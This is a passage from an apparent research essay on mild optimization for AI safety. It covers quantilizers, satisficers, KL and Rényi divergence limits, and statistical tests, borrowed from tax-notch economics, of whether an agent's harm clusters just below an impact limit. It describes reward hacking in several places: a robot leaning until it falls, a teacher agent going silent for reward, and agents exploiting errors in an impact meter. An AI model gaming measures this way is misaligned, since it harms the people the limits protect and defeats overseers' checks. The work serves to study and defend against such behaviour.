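A maximizer has no such guarantee. If it always carries out a plan that the operators would choose once in a million times, it multiplies the expected harm from that plan by a million. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, no other method with the quantilizer's guarantee does better on the task. This is because an agent allowed to multiply each plan's probability by at most 1/q gains the most by doing so for the highest-ranked plans, as a quantilizer does.

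### Why harm does not collect at the line

In the running example, suppose human operators usually choose mild plans. The impact of these plans is exponentially distributed with a mean of 10, so about 1 plan in 22,000 reaches the catastrophe threshold of 100. The table shows what happens if an agent quantilizes over these plans with no impact limit.

| Agent | Average impact | Average gain | Chance of catastrophe |
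|---|---|---|---|
| Human operators | 10 | 56 | 0.005% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 33 | 114 | 0.05% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 56 | 149 | 0.5% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.001 | 79 | 178 | 4.5% |
| Maximizer | 150 | 245 | certain |

With q at 0.01, the quantilizer picks only plans with an impact above 46, and most are not far above it. Fewer than 1 in 100 of its picks fall between 90 and 100, whereas a maximizer with a hard limit of 90 would choose 90 every time. The quantilizer doesn't favor the best of its top plans, so plans closer to the threshold are rarer among its choices, just as they are among the operators' plans.

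A quantilizer also doesn't become more dangerous when the same plans bring more gain. Doubling the gain at every level of impact leaves the ranking of plans unchanged, so the quantilizer's average impact stays at 56. Under a constant penalty of 2 per unit of impact, the same doubling raised the agent's impact from 25 to 100. A quantilizer would be no more likely to choose even Hobson's plan with a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ than an equally common plan that barely made the top fraction.

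All of this depends on the base distribution. If the base plans were spread evenly between 0 and 150, a third of them would be catastrophic, and the top 1% would all have an impact above 148. Taylor et al. consider choosing the base distribution the main problem with quantilizers. Designers need a distribution from which a random plan is safe but a random plan in the top 1% is likely to solve the task.

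### What a quantilizer gives up

With q at 0.01, the quantilizer gains 149 on average, compared with 190 for a maximizer at a limit of 90. The loss can be much larger on hard problems. If only one human plan in a million would cure a disease, q has to be about one in a million for the agent to have a good chance of finding it. The guarantee then puts no useful limit on the chance of a catastrophe that is equally rare among human plans.

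The guarantee also assumes that the agent's objective leaves out only harms. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extends the guarantee to cases where the objective leaves out benefits too. Suppose 99% of the operators' plans bring an unmeasured benefit of 1 and the other 1% do unmeasured harm of 99. The unmeasured effects cancel on average, so the operators' behavior looks harmless. But if the harmful plans also score best, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does 99 units of harm every time. Carey proves that when unmeasured benefits have no upper bound, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

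Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one, a robot was supposed to hop forward but earned points for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximize the points leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers learned from the best-scoring human demonstrations and beat the maximizers on all three tasks. However, they did somewhat worse than imitating all the demonstrations on two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied. On the hopping task, only the quantilizer with q at 0.01 did much better than imitation.

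Repeated choices weaken the protection. An agent with a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe per choice has a 63% chance of causing one within 100 choices. The operators, with a risk of 1 in 10,000 per choice, would have a total risk of about 1% over the same 100 choices. Designers who want to guarantee that the agent's total risk is no higher than the operators' have to set q to 1, which makes the agent imitate the operators.

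The problem is worse if the agent quantilizes each step of a plan separately. With q at 0.01, three steps can make a particular sequence a million times as likely as under the base distribution. Three unusual steps may be catastrophic together even if each is harmless by itself. Quantilizers are also difficult to build, and a contributor to the newsletter of the research organization Forethought says that how to train one is an open problem.

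### Aiming for good enough

A satisficer accepts any plan that reaches a set level of success. Taylor et al. discuss the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion to build AI systems this way. It would work if the agent came across easy plans before extreme ones. But if people ask an agent for at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% certainty, the first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, and that plan meets the target.

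In the running example, a satisficer that needs a gain of at least 120 can accept any impact from 36 to 150. If it chose an impact at random from that range, it would cause a catastrophe about 44% of the time. A satisficer might also build a maximizer to do the job for it, since that is an effective way to meet a target. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer would avoid this if its base distribution made such delegation very unlikely.

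Aspiration-based designs also set an upper limit on the target. If the agent has to gain between 120 and 130, its impact has to be between 36 and 42, and a plan that gains 150 fails because it exceeds the limit. The target should be an expected result. Taylor et al. imagine an agent told to make only 1,000 paperclips that uses every resource it has to make sure it has done so. If the target is an expected total of about 1,000, a plan that already meets it gains nothing from more checking.

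But two equally successful plans can do very different amounts of harm. Suppose the agent can gain 125 through either a careful plan with an impact of 39 or a wasteful one with an impact of 95. Both meet the target, so the agent needs some other reason to choose the careful plan. Designers could tell it to choose the qualifying plan with the lowest measured impact, but it would then search for plans whose impact the measure understates. Drawing at random from the trusted plans that qualify would avoid this.

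Setting a very ambitious target causes the same problem that El-Mhamdi and Hoang found with strict selection. Kwa and colleagues model a satisficer as an agent that picks at random among plans whose measured score is above a threshold. If the errors in that score are heavy-tailed and independent of true value, plans that pass a high enough threshold are no better on average than plans chosen without one.

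### Limits on divergence from a trusted policy

The KL penalty used in training language models keeps a model close to a trusted policy, usually the original model. KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's choices, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each choice is under the new policy than under the trusted one. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. If the new policy always makes a choice that the trusted policy makes once in 22,000 times, the divergence is about 10 nats.

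Because KL divergence is an average, it can stay small while the probability of a rare choice rises enormously. In Kwa and colleagues' 2024 proof, this is why the penalty fails when reward errors are heavy-tailed. For example, suppose the trusted policy's score exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A new policy could raise the chance of a score above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵. That adds at least 10 to the average score, but the divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise the same chance to at most 10⁻¹⁶.

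Kwa and colleagues expect a cap on divergence to fail too. They imagine a model that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits an error in the reward, and how extreme those exploits are. Once exploits bring most of the reward, the model can give up quality and use the divergence this frees to make the exploits more extreme. Kwa and colleagues therefore think true quality would probably fall back to about its original level.

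When errors are light-tailed, a cap on divergence does limit how far the average reward can rise. Kwa and colleagues searched for text that one open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, would score far too highly. Using their highest-scoring text in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a divergence of 13 nats, so there was little to gain from exploiting this loophole.

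Later papers describe other limits of the penalty. For a penalty weight β, the best policy gives each output x a probability proportional to

π(x) · exp(R(x) / β)

where π(x) is its probability under the trusted policy and R(x) is its measured reward. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, points out that the reward alone decides between two outputs that the trusted policy makes equally often. With β at 0.1, an output that scores one point higher becomes about 22,000 times as likely as the other, even if it is really worse.

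*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adds that, when the reward is flawed, the penalty gives near-optimal results only if the trusted policy is already good enough. Reducing β lets the agent exploit the flaws. In the image-generation experiments of *iADD* (2026), a KL penalty made exploitation less common, but the paper's own method did better without one.

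Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose Rényi divergence instead, a family of measures whose higher orders give more weight to choices that the new policy has made much more likely. At infinite order, only the largest increase counts, and a quantilizer caps that increase at a factor of 1/q. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence keeps the reward bounded for a class of heavy-tailed errors that excludes power laws. In their experiments, the measured reward also stayed closer to a more trustworthy reward with higher orders than with KL divergence.

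### When the trusted policy is itself a guess

A limit on divergence from a policy protects people only if that policy is safe. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines the case where the policy is a model that imitates trusted people. An imitator can't be sure what people would do in a new situation, so it gives some probability to things they would never do. Suppose a plant's operators would never disable an alarm, but the imitator gives this a 1 in 1,000 chance. An agent that always disables the alarm has a divergence of about 7 nats from the imitator but an infinite divergence from the operators.

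The theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of human behavior and favors short ones. For each program that fits the data, another behaves identically until some simple event happens for the first time, then switches to maximizing reward. Data from before the event can't rule out the second program, and it is only slightly longer, so the imitator must give it a non-negligible probability. An agent can therefore wait for such an event and then get nearly the maximum reward while keeping its total divergence from the imitator small. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

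Cohen and colleagues also trained an agent to play a teacher in written conversations, with the language model Mixtral as both the trusted policy and the student. The agent earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. They first tried a constant penalty on divergence from the trusted policy, but a weak penalty no longer restrained the agent once it found a high-reward strategy, and a strong one kept it from learning at all. They then set a fixed limit on divergence of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

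With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. It used much of its budget early on to start this pattern, and continuing took little more of it. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent less consistently but still used almost the whole budget. In comparisons of conversations, GPT-3.5-turbo chose Mixtral's original teacher over the 10-nat agent about 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent about 89%.

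When the conversations were longer but the budget stayed the same, empty replies were about as common or more common. Behavior can therefore change completely even when the divergence per word is low, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to monitor the total divergence instead. The experiment doesn't test the full theorem, because Mixtral is not an ideal imitator and the agent was not a strong optimizer.

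One proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted people gives it. If the set of plausible models includes the true one, an agent that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to the people. The agent has to ask for help when the models disagree too much. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of the imitator. Quantilizers need a similar safeguard. If an imitator gives a catastrophic plan a 1 in 1,000 chance, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 might choose that plan every time, even if no person ever would.

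### Combining mild optimization with an impact limit

Turner at first suspected that low impact and mild optimization were the same problem, but had dropped the idea by 2018. An agent can search extremely hard for ways to keep its measured impact low. Taylor et al. imagine one that uses every resource it has to stop bystanders from noticing it. Turner speculated that an AUP agent might limit its own search, because extra computing uses energy and so has an impact, but didn't know how to analyze that case.

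Combining quantilization with an impact limit helps most when the impact measure is inaccurate. In the earlier example with a limit of 90 and measurement errors with a standard deviation of 5, a maximizer picked a plan with a true impact of about 106. If the agent instead quantilizes over the human operators' plans that pass the same limit, with q at 0.01, its chance of causing a catastrophe is about 1 in 60,000, compared with about 1 in 220 for the quantilizer without a limit. Few human plans are catastrophic, the limit rules out most of those, and the quantilizer can make the remaining ones at most about 100 times as likely.

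The combination helps much less if the base distribution contains many drastic plans. If base plans are spread evenly between 0 and 150 and the impact measure is accurate, the top 1% of the plans within the limit have an impact between 89 and 90, so the harm is again just below the limit.

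## Testing whether harm collects below the limit

Designers can check whether harm clusters just below the limit by running an agent on many tasks, preferably in simulation, and plotting the measured impact of every run. If the limit is 90, a single run at 88 shows little, because that task may have needed 88 units of impact. Hundreds of runs just under 90, with almost none above, are harder to explain by chance.

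The designers can then move the limit and see whether the cluster moves too. They can also let the agent search harder, and compare measured impact with a measure of harm not used in its training. Economists use similar methods to study people and firms near legal cutoffs, and their results show what each step can reveal.

### Kinks, notches and excess mass

A kink is a point where the tax or penalty on each additional unit changes, such as an income above which each extra dollar is taxed at a higher rate. A notch is a point where the total tax or penalty jumps, such as an income at which earning one more dollar raises the tax on every dollar. An AI agent faces a kink if its impact is unpenalized up to an allowance and penalized per unit beyond it. A hard veto is an extreme notch, because no gain can make up for crossing the limit.

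Either kind of cutoff can make cases pile up just below it. The excess mass is the number of cases there beyond what one would expect without the rule, and the missing mass is the shortfall above the cutoff.

Suppose the agent in the running example faces 1,000 tasks. On each task, its gain follows the usual curve up to some useful amount of impact and then stops rising. This useful amount varies across tasks, spread evenly between 0 and 150. The table shows how many runs of a strong optimizer end in each range.

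| Measured impact | No limit | Limit of 90 | Limit of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to 60 | 33 | 33 | 633 |
| 85 to 90 | 33 | 433 | 0 |
| Above 90 | 400 | 0 | 0 |

With a limit of 90, the excess mass just below it is 400 runs, 12 times the number expected in that range. The missing mass above the limit is also 400 runs. Runs spread out below 90, or ending well short of it, would have counted against the worry that harm collects just below the limit.

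A milder notch moves fewer runs down to the cutoff. If the designers replaced the veto with a single penalty of 20 for exceeding 90, the agent would still go past 90 on tasks where it could use more than 110 units, because the extra gain would exceed the penalty. Only the runs that would have ended between 90 and 110 would move down to 90, leaving a gap in that range.

A kink in the penalty leaves no gap just above the limit. If the first 80 units of impact carry no penalty and each further unit carries a penalty of 2, an agent with 1.8 times the usual gain stops at 81. Designers who see a spike with a gap above it can therefore suspect that the agent is responding to a jump in the penalty.

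Economists rarely know what people would have done without a tax, so they estimate it by fitting a smooth curve to the cases far from the cutoff and extending it through the region near the cutoff. Designers of an AI agent can often run the same tasks in a simulator with no limit and compare the results directly.

### Taxpayers and carmakers at notches

Pakistan's income tax had unusually steep notches, which are cutoffs where the total tax owed jumps. Each person paid a single rate on their whole income, and the rate rose at each cutoff. A self-employed person who earned one rupee more than 500,000 owed an extra 12,500 rupees. Waseem (2013), in *Essays on Taxation in Limited Tax Capacity Environment*, describes a study of these notches with the economist Henrik Kleven that used about four million tax returns for 2006 to 2009.

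Incomes in a range just above each cutoff leave a person with less after tax than an income at the cutoff would. Economists call this a dominated range, because anyone in it could work less and keep more. If everyone understood the tax and could adjust their income freely, nobody would be in that range.

Waseem and Kleven found a spike in the number of people below every cutoff and fewer people than expected above it. At the four higher cutoffs they analyzed in detail for the self-employed, the excess was 1.7 to 5.5 times the number of people expected in a 500-rupee band. The shortfall faded out about 35,000 to 40,000 rupees above each cutoff.

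These spikes were large because the notches were so steep, and they didn't require people to be very sensitive to tax. At most cutoffs, by the study's lower estimates, a 10% increase in the share of extra income that people keep would raise the reported income of the self-employed by only about 0.5% to 1.5%. Similarly, an agent's actions can cluster at a hard limit even if extra impact is worth little to the agent.

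Many cutoffs were also round numbers, which people tend to report anyway. About 60% of the self-employed reported their income in whole thousands. Waseem and Kleven analyzed the rest separately. For the full sample, they used the spikes at equally round numbers without a notch to estimate the effect of rounding, then subtracted it. AI designers can avoid the problem by testing limits such as 87 instead of 90.

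Companies respond to notches too. Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, studied two American fuel-economy policies, the Gas Guzzler Tax and the mandatory fuel-economy labels. At certain cutoffs, a slightly better rating brings a lower tax or a better label, and carmakers manipulated their ratings to just qualify. A carmaker that can adjust a design in small steps is probably a better comparison for a strong optimizer than a worker on a fixed salary.

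### Moving the limit

A spike at the limit could be a coincidence if many tasks happen to need that much impact. If the designers lower the limit from 90 to 60 and the spike moves to 60, the limit is almost certainly the cause. If the spike stays in place when they raise the limit, something else explains it.

Pakistan's company tax provided a test of this kind. Most firms had to pay 35% of their profits or 0.5% of their turnover, whichever was larger. The two amounts were equal when profits were 1.43% of turnover, and reported profit rates clustered at this kink. The government dropped the turnover tax in 2008, restored it in 2009 and doubled its rate in 2010, which moved the kink.

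| Years | Location of the kink, as profit per turnover | Excess mass |
|---|---|---|
| 2006, 2007 and 2009 | 1.43% | 4.44 |
| 2008 | none | 0.02 |
| 2010 | 2.86% | 2.05 |

When the kink moved, the cluster at the old location disappeared and a smaller cluster formed at the new one. Waseem and coauthors attribute most of the response to changes in tax evasion, because the turnover tax gave firms no reason to overstate their costs.

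Some kinks have a less visible effect. *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) describes a 2008 reform that in effect replaced each notch for wage earners with two kinks at other incomes. The spikes and missing mass at the old cutoffs disappeared, but the new kinks produced little clustering, none of it statistically significant. A person who narrowly misses a kink loses very little, so an imprecise optimizer may produce no spike there.

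A smooth distribution around the edge of a free allowance is therefore weaker evidence of safety than one around a hard limit. Designers also have to let the agent adapt when the limit changes, because an agent trained under a limit of 90 may need retraining before its behavior reflects a limit of 60.

### Friction and stronger optimizers

Many Pakistani taxpayers didn't respond to the notches. Waseem and Kleven measured this by comparing the number of people in each dominated range with the number expected there without the tax. The actual number was 51% to 86% of the expected number among the self-employed, and about 90% among wage earners.

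Friction is economists' term for whatever stops people from responding. Fixed contracts make it hard for wage earners to change their pay, and some people misunderstand the tax. Between 15% and 30% of people in the dominated ranges reported a tax bill that didn't match their income, compared with about 5% to 10% of those just below a cutoff. Friction declined slowly over the four years, and almost everybody left the dominated ranges within three years of entering them.

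To estimate how much clustering there would be without friction, Waseem and Kleven divided the observed excess mass by the share of people who responded. The result was two to seven times the observed excess for the self-employed and about ten times for wage earners.

Designers can use the same correction for a weak agent. Suppose the agent faces the 1,000 tasks under a limit of 90, and a rejected plan earns nothing, so submitting a plan above 90 is always a mistake. Without a limit, 400 plans would be above 90. If the agent still submits 360 such plans under the limit, it has changed only 10% of the 400, and the excess at the limit is 40. Dividing 40 by 10% gives 400, the excess for a perfect optimizer.

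This assumes that the unresponsive runs would behave like the responsive ones if they could. For taxpayers, Waseem and Kleven treat such estimates as a lower bound, because friction is probably greater further above the cutoff, where moving down brings less benefit.

An AI agent has no employment contract to renegotiate, and it can reread the rule before every plan, so much of the friction that keeps people from adjusting to a tax threshold should matter less for a capable agent. The tax data can't confirm this prediction, but designers can test it by repeating the same tasks with more search, for example by letting the agent compare 100 plans instead of one.

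The result supports the worry if the excess mass grows with search while fewer plans exceed the limit, and counts against it if the whole distribution shifts downward, because then the extra search is removing harm that brought no reward. Some of the robot tasks described earlier would probably show this downward shift, since the agents with the highest costs there didn't earn the most reward.

### Measured impact and a separate measure of harm

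French firms show why a cluster in one measure needs checking against another. A firm with 50 or more employees must set up a works council, a health and safety committee, and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) examined tax records for about 2.2 million firms a year from 1995 to 2007, concentrating on roughly 200,000 manufacturers.

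Unusually many firms had between about 46 and 49 employees. The number of firms dropped sharply at 50 employees and stayed low for a range above that. Large firms of every size were also rarer than the pattern among small firms would predict. Garicano and colleagues estimated from these changes that the rules cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labor would.

Some firms still appeared just above 50 employees. Garicano and colleagues attribute this partly to errors in measuring firm size, because the rules for counting employees vary between laws. In their model, a moderate error spreads the spike at 49 into a broad bulge, and a large one nearly hides the rule's effect. Random variation in an agent's results could hide clustering in the same way. Designers should therefore also record the impact the agent expected when it chose each plan, since these expected impacts may cluster even when the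 actual results don't.

Employers report their own headcount in the tax records. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) recalculated headcounts from payroll records, which are harder to manipulate, and the spike at 49 disappeared. Many firms that reported 49 employees had more.

The details suggest that this was deliberate. The share of firms that under-reported their size jumped from about 50% to 70% when their real size reached 50 employees. Under-reporting by one employee became more common at a real size of 50, and by two at 51, as one would expect if firms were aiming to report 49. Rounding errors or different definitions of an employee would not produce jumps at exactly these points.

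Under-reporting seems to have helped firms avoid the rules, because compliance depended on the size they reported. The share of firms with a works council rose from around 25% to 60% when reported size passed 49. Askenazy and colleagues therefore urge caution about cost estimates that assume firms obey the rules at their real size. Garicano and colleagues had found similar costs using payroll data, because their estimate depends more on the shortage of larger firms than on the spike.

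For an AI agent, measured impact corresponds to the reported number of employees, and an independent measure of harm corresponds to the payroll records. The independent measure might be an inspector's count of damaged objects, or a human estimate of what repairs would cost. Comparing the two measures run by run can separate several explanations for a spike at the limit:

| Measured impact | Independent measure of harm | Likely explanation |
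|---|---|---|
| Clusters at the limit | Rises with measured impact | The agent does as much harm as the rule permits |
| Clusters at the limit | Stays low | The agent uses its allowance on mostly harmless changes |
| Clusters at the limit | Often exceeds what the limit should allow | The agent exploits errors in the impact measure |
| Stays well below the limit | Is high | The impact measure misses an important kind of harm |

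Only the result in the second row is reassuring. The result in the third is more dangerous than the original worry, because the safety margin no longer protects anyone. Designers also have to keep the independent measure out of training and plan selection, since an agent that has to pass it will learn to exploit its errors too.

### Boundary proximity

A reviewer who can't see every run may still have the agent's average cost. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* defines a statistic called boundary proximity, which is

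|Ĉ − d|

where Ĉ is the average cost measured in evaluation and d is the budget. An agent with an average impact of 88 under a limit of 90 has a boundary proximity of 2, so despite the name, a lower number means that it is closer to the limit.

The paper treats a small gap between the limit and the agent's average as a success. If the limit is on harm to people, a reviewer should treat a small gap as a warning that the agent leaves little room for error. The warning is stronger if the gap shrinks from one version of the agent to the next. For example, if the limit is 90 and three successive versions average 60, 75 and 85, the gap shrinks from 30 to 15 to 5, and the next version may leave no room at all.

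A low value at one limit may also be a coincidence. The table compares two invented agents under three limits.

| Limit | Agent A: average impact | Agent A: boundary proximity | Agent B: average impact | Agent B: boundary proximity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 58 | 2 | 58 | 2 |
| 90 | 88 | 2 | 58 | 32 |
| 120 | 118 | 2 | 58 | 62 |

Agent A's impact changes with the limit, so raising the limit would probably increase the harm it does. Agent B just needs about 58 units for its work. A reviewer who saw only the results for a limit of 60 couldn't tell them apart.

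Because the formula uses an absolute value, averages of 85 and 95 both give a boundary proximity of 5 under a limit of 90, even though 95 is over the limit. Reviewers should ask for the signed difference. They also need the full distribution, because some runs can be catastrophic even when the average is safe.

Being close to the limit doesn't show that an agent gains from its impact, and the paper warns against using the statistic as a general substitute for reward.

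### An experiment with a language-model agent

Cohen and colleagues' teacher agent nearly used up its budget, but that budget limited how far it could diverge from a trusted model, not how much harm it could do. A fairly small experiment could set an explicit harm limit and test whether harm clusters just below it.

The agent could manage a simulated paint factory and earn revenue for filling orders, with most orders releasing some solvent into a river. Its instructions would set a daily limit on the release, and a day over the limit would earn nothing. The researchers would prepare 200 days with different orders, so that the most profitable release varied evenly from 0 to 100 liters. They would run each day under four conditions:

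- no limit
- a limit of 53 liters
- a limit of 71 liters
- no limit, but instructions that mention 53 liters as last year's average

The last condition matters because language models may repeat a number they have just read. If releases cluster at 53 in that condition too, the cluster under the real limit may not come from optimization. The researchers would run every condition both with the agent's first plan and with the most profitable of 20 plans, for a total of 1,600 runs.

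Without clustering, about 8 of the 200 days should have releases between 49 and 53 liters. If the agent used its full allowance whenever it benefited from doing so, there would be about 102 such days. Even if it did so on only a fifth of the days when it benefited, there would be about 27, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The cluster should also move to 71 liters when the limit does.

The simulator would also count dead fish, which would not appear in the instructions or the score. To see whether the agent exploits errors, the researchers could make the solvent meter read too low when the drain runs slowly. If the agent discovers this, the metered release will stay near the limit while more fish die. If clusters appear only when the agent compares 20 plans, a test of its first plans alone would have missed them.
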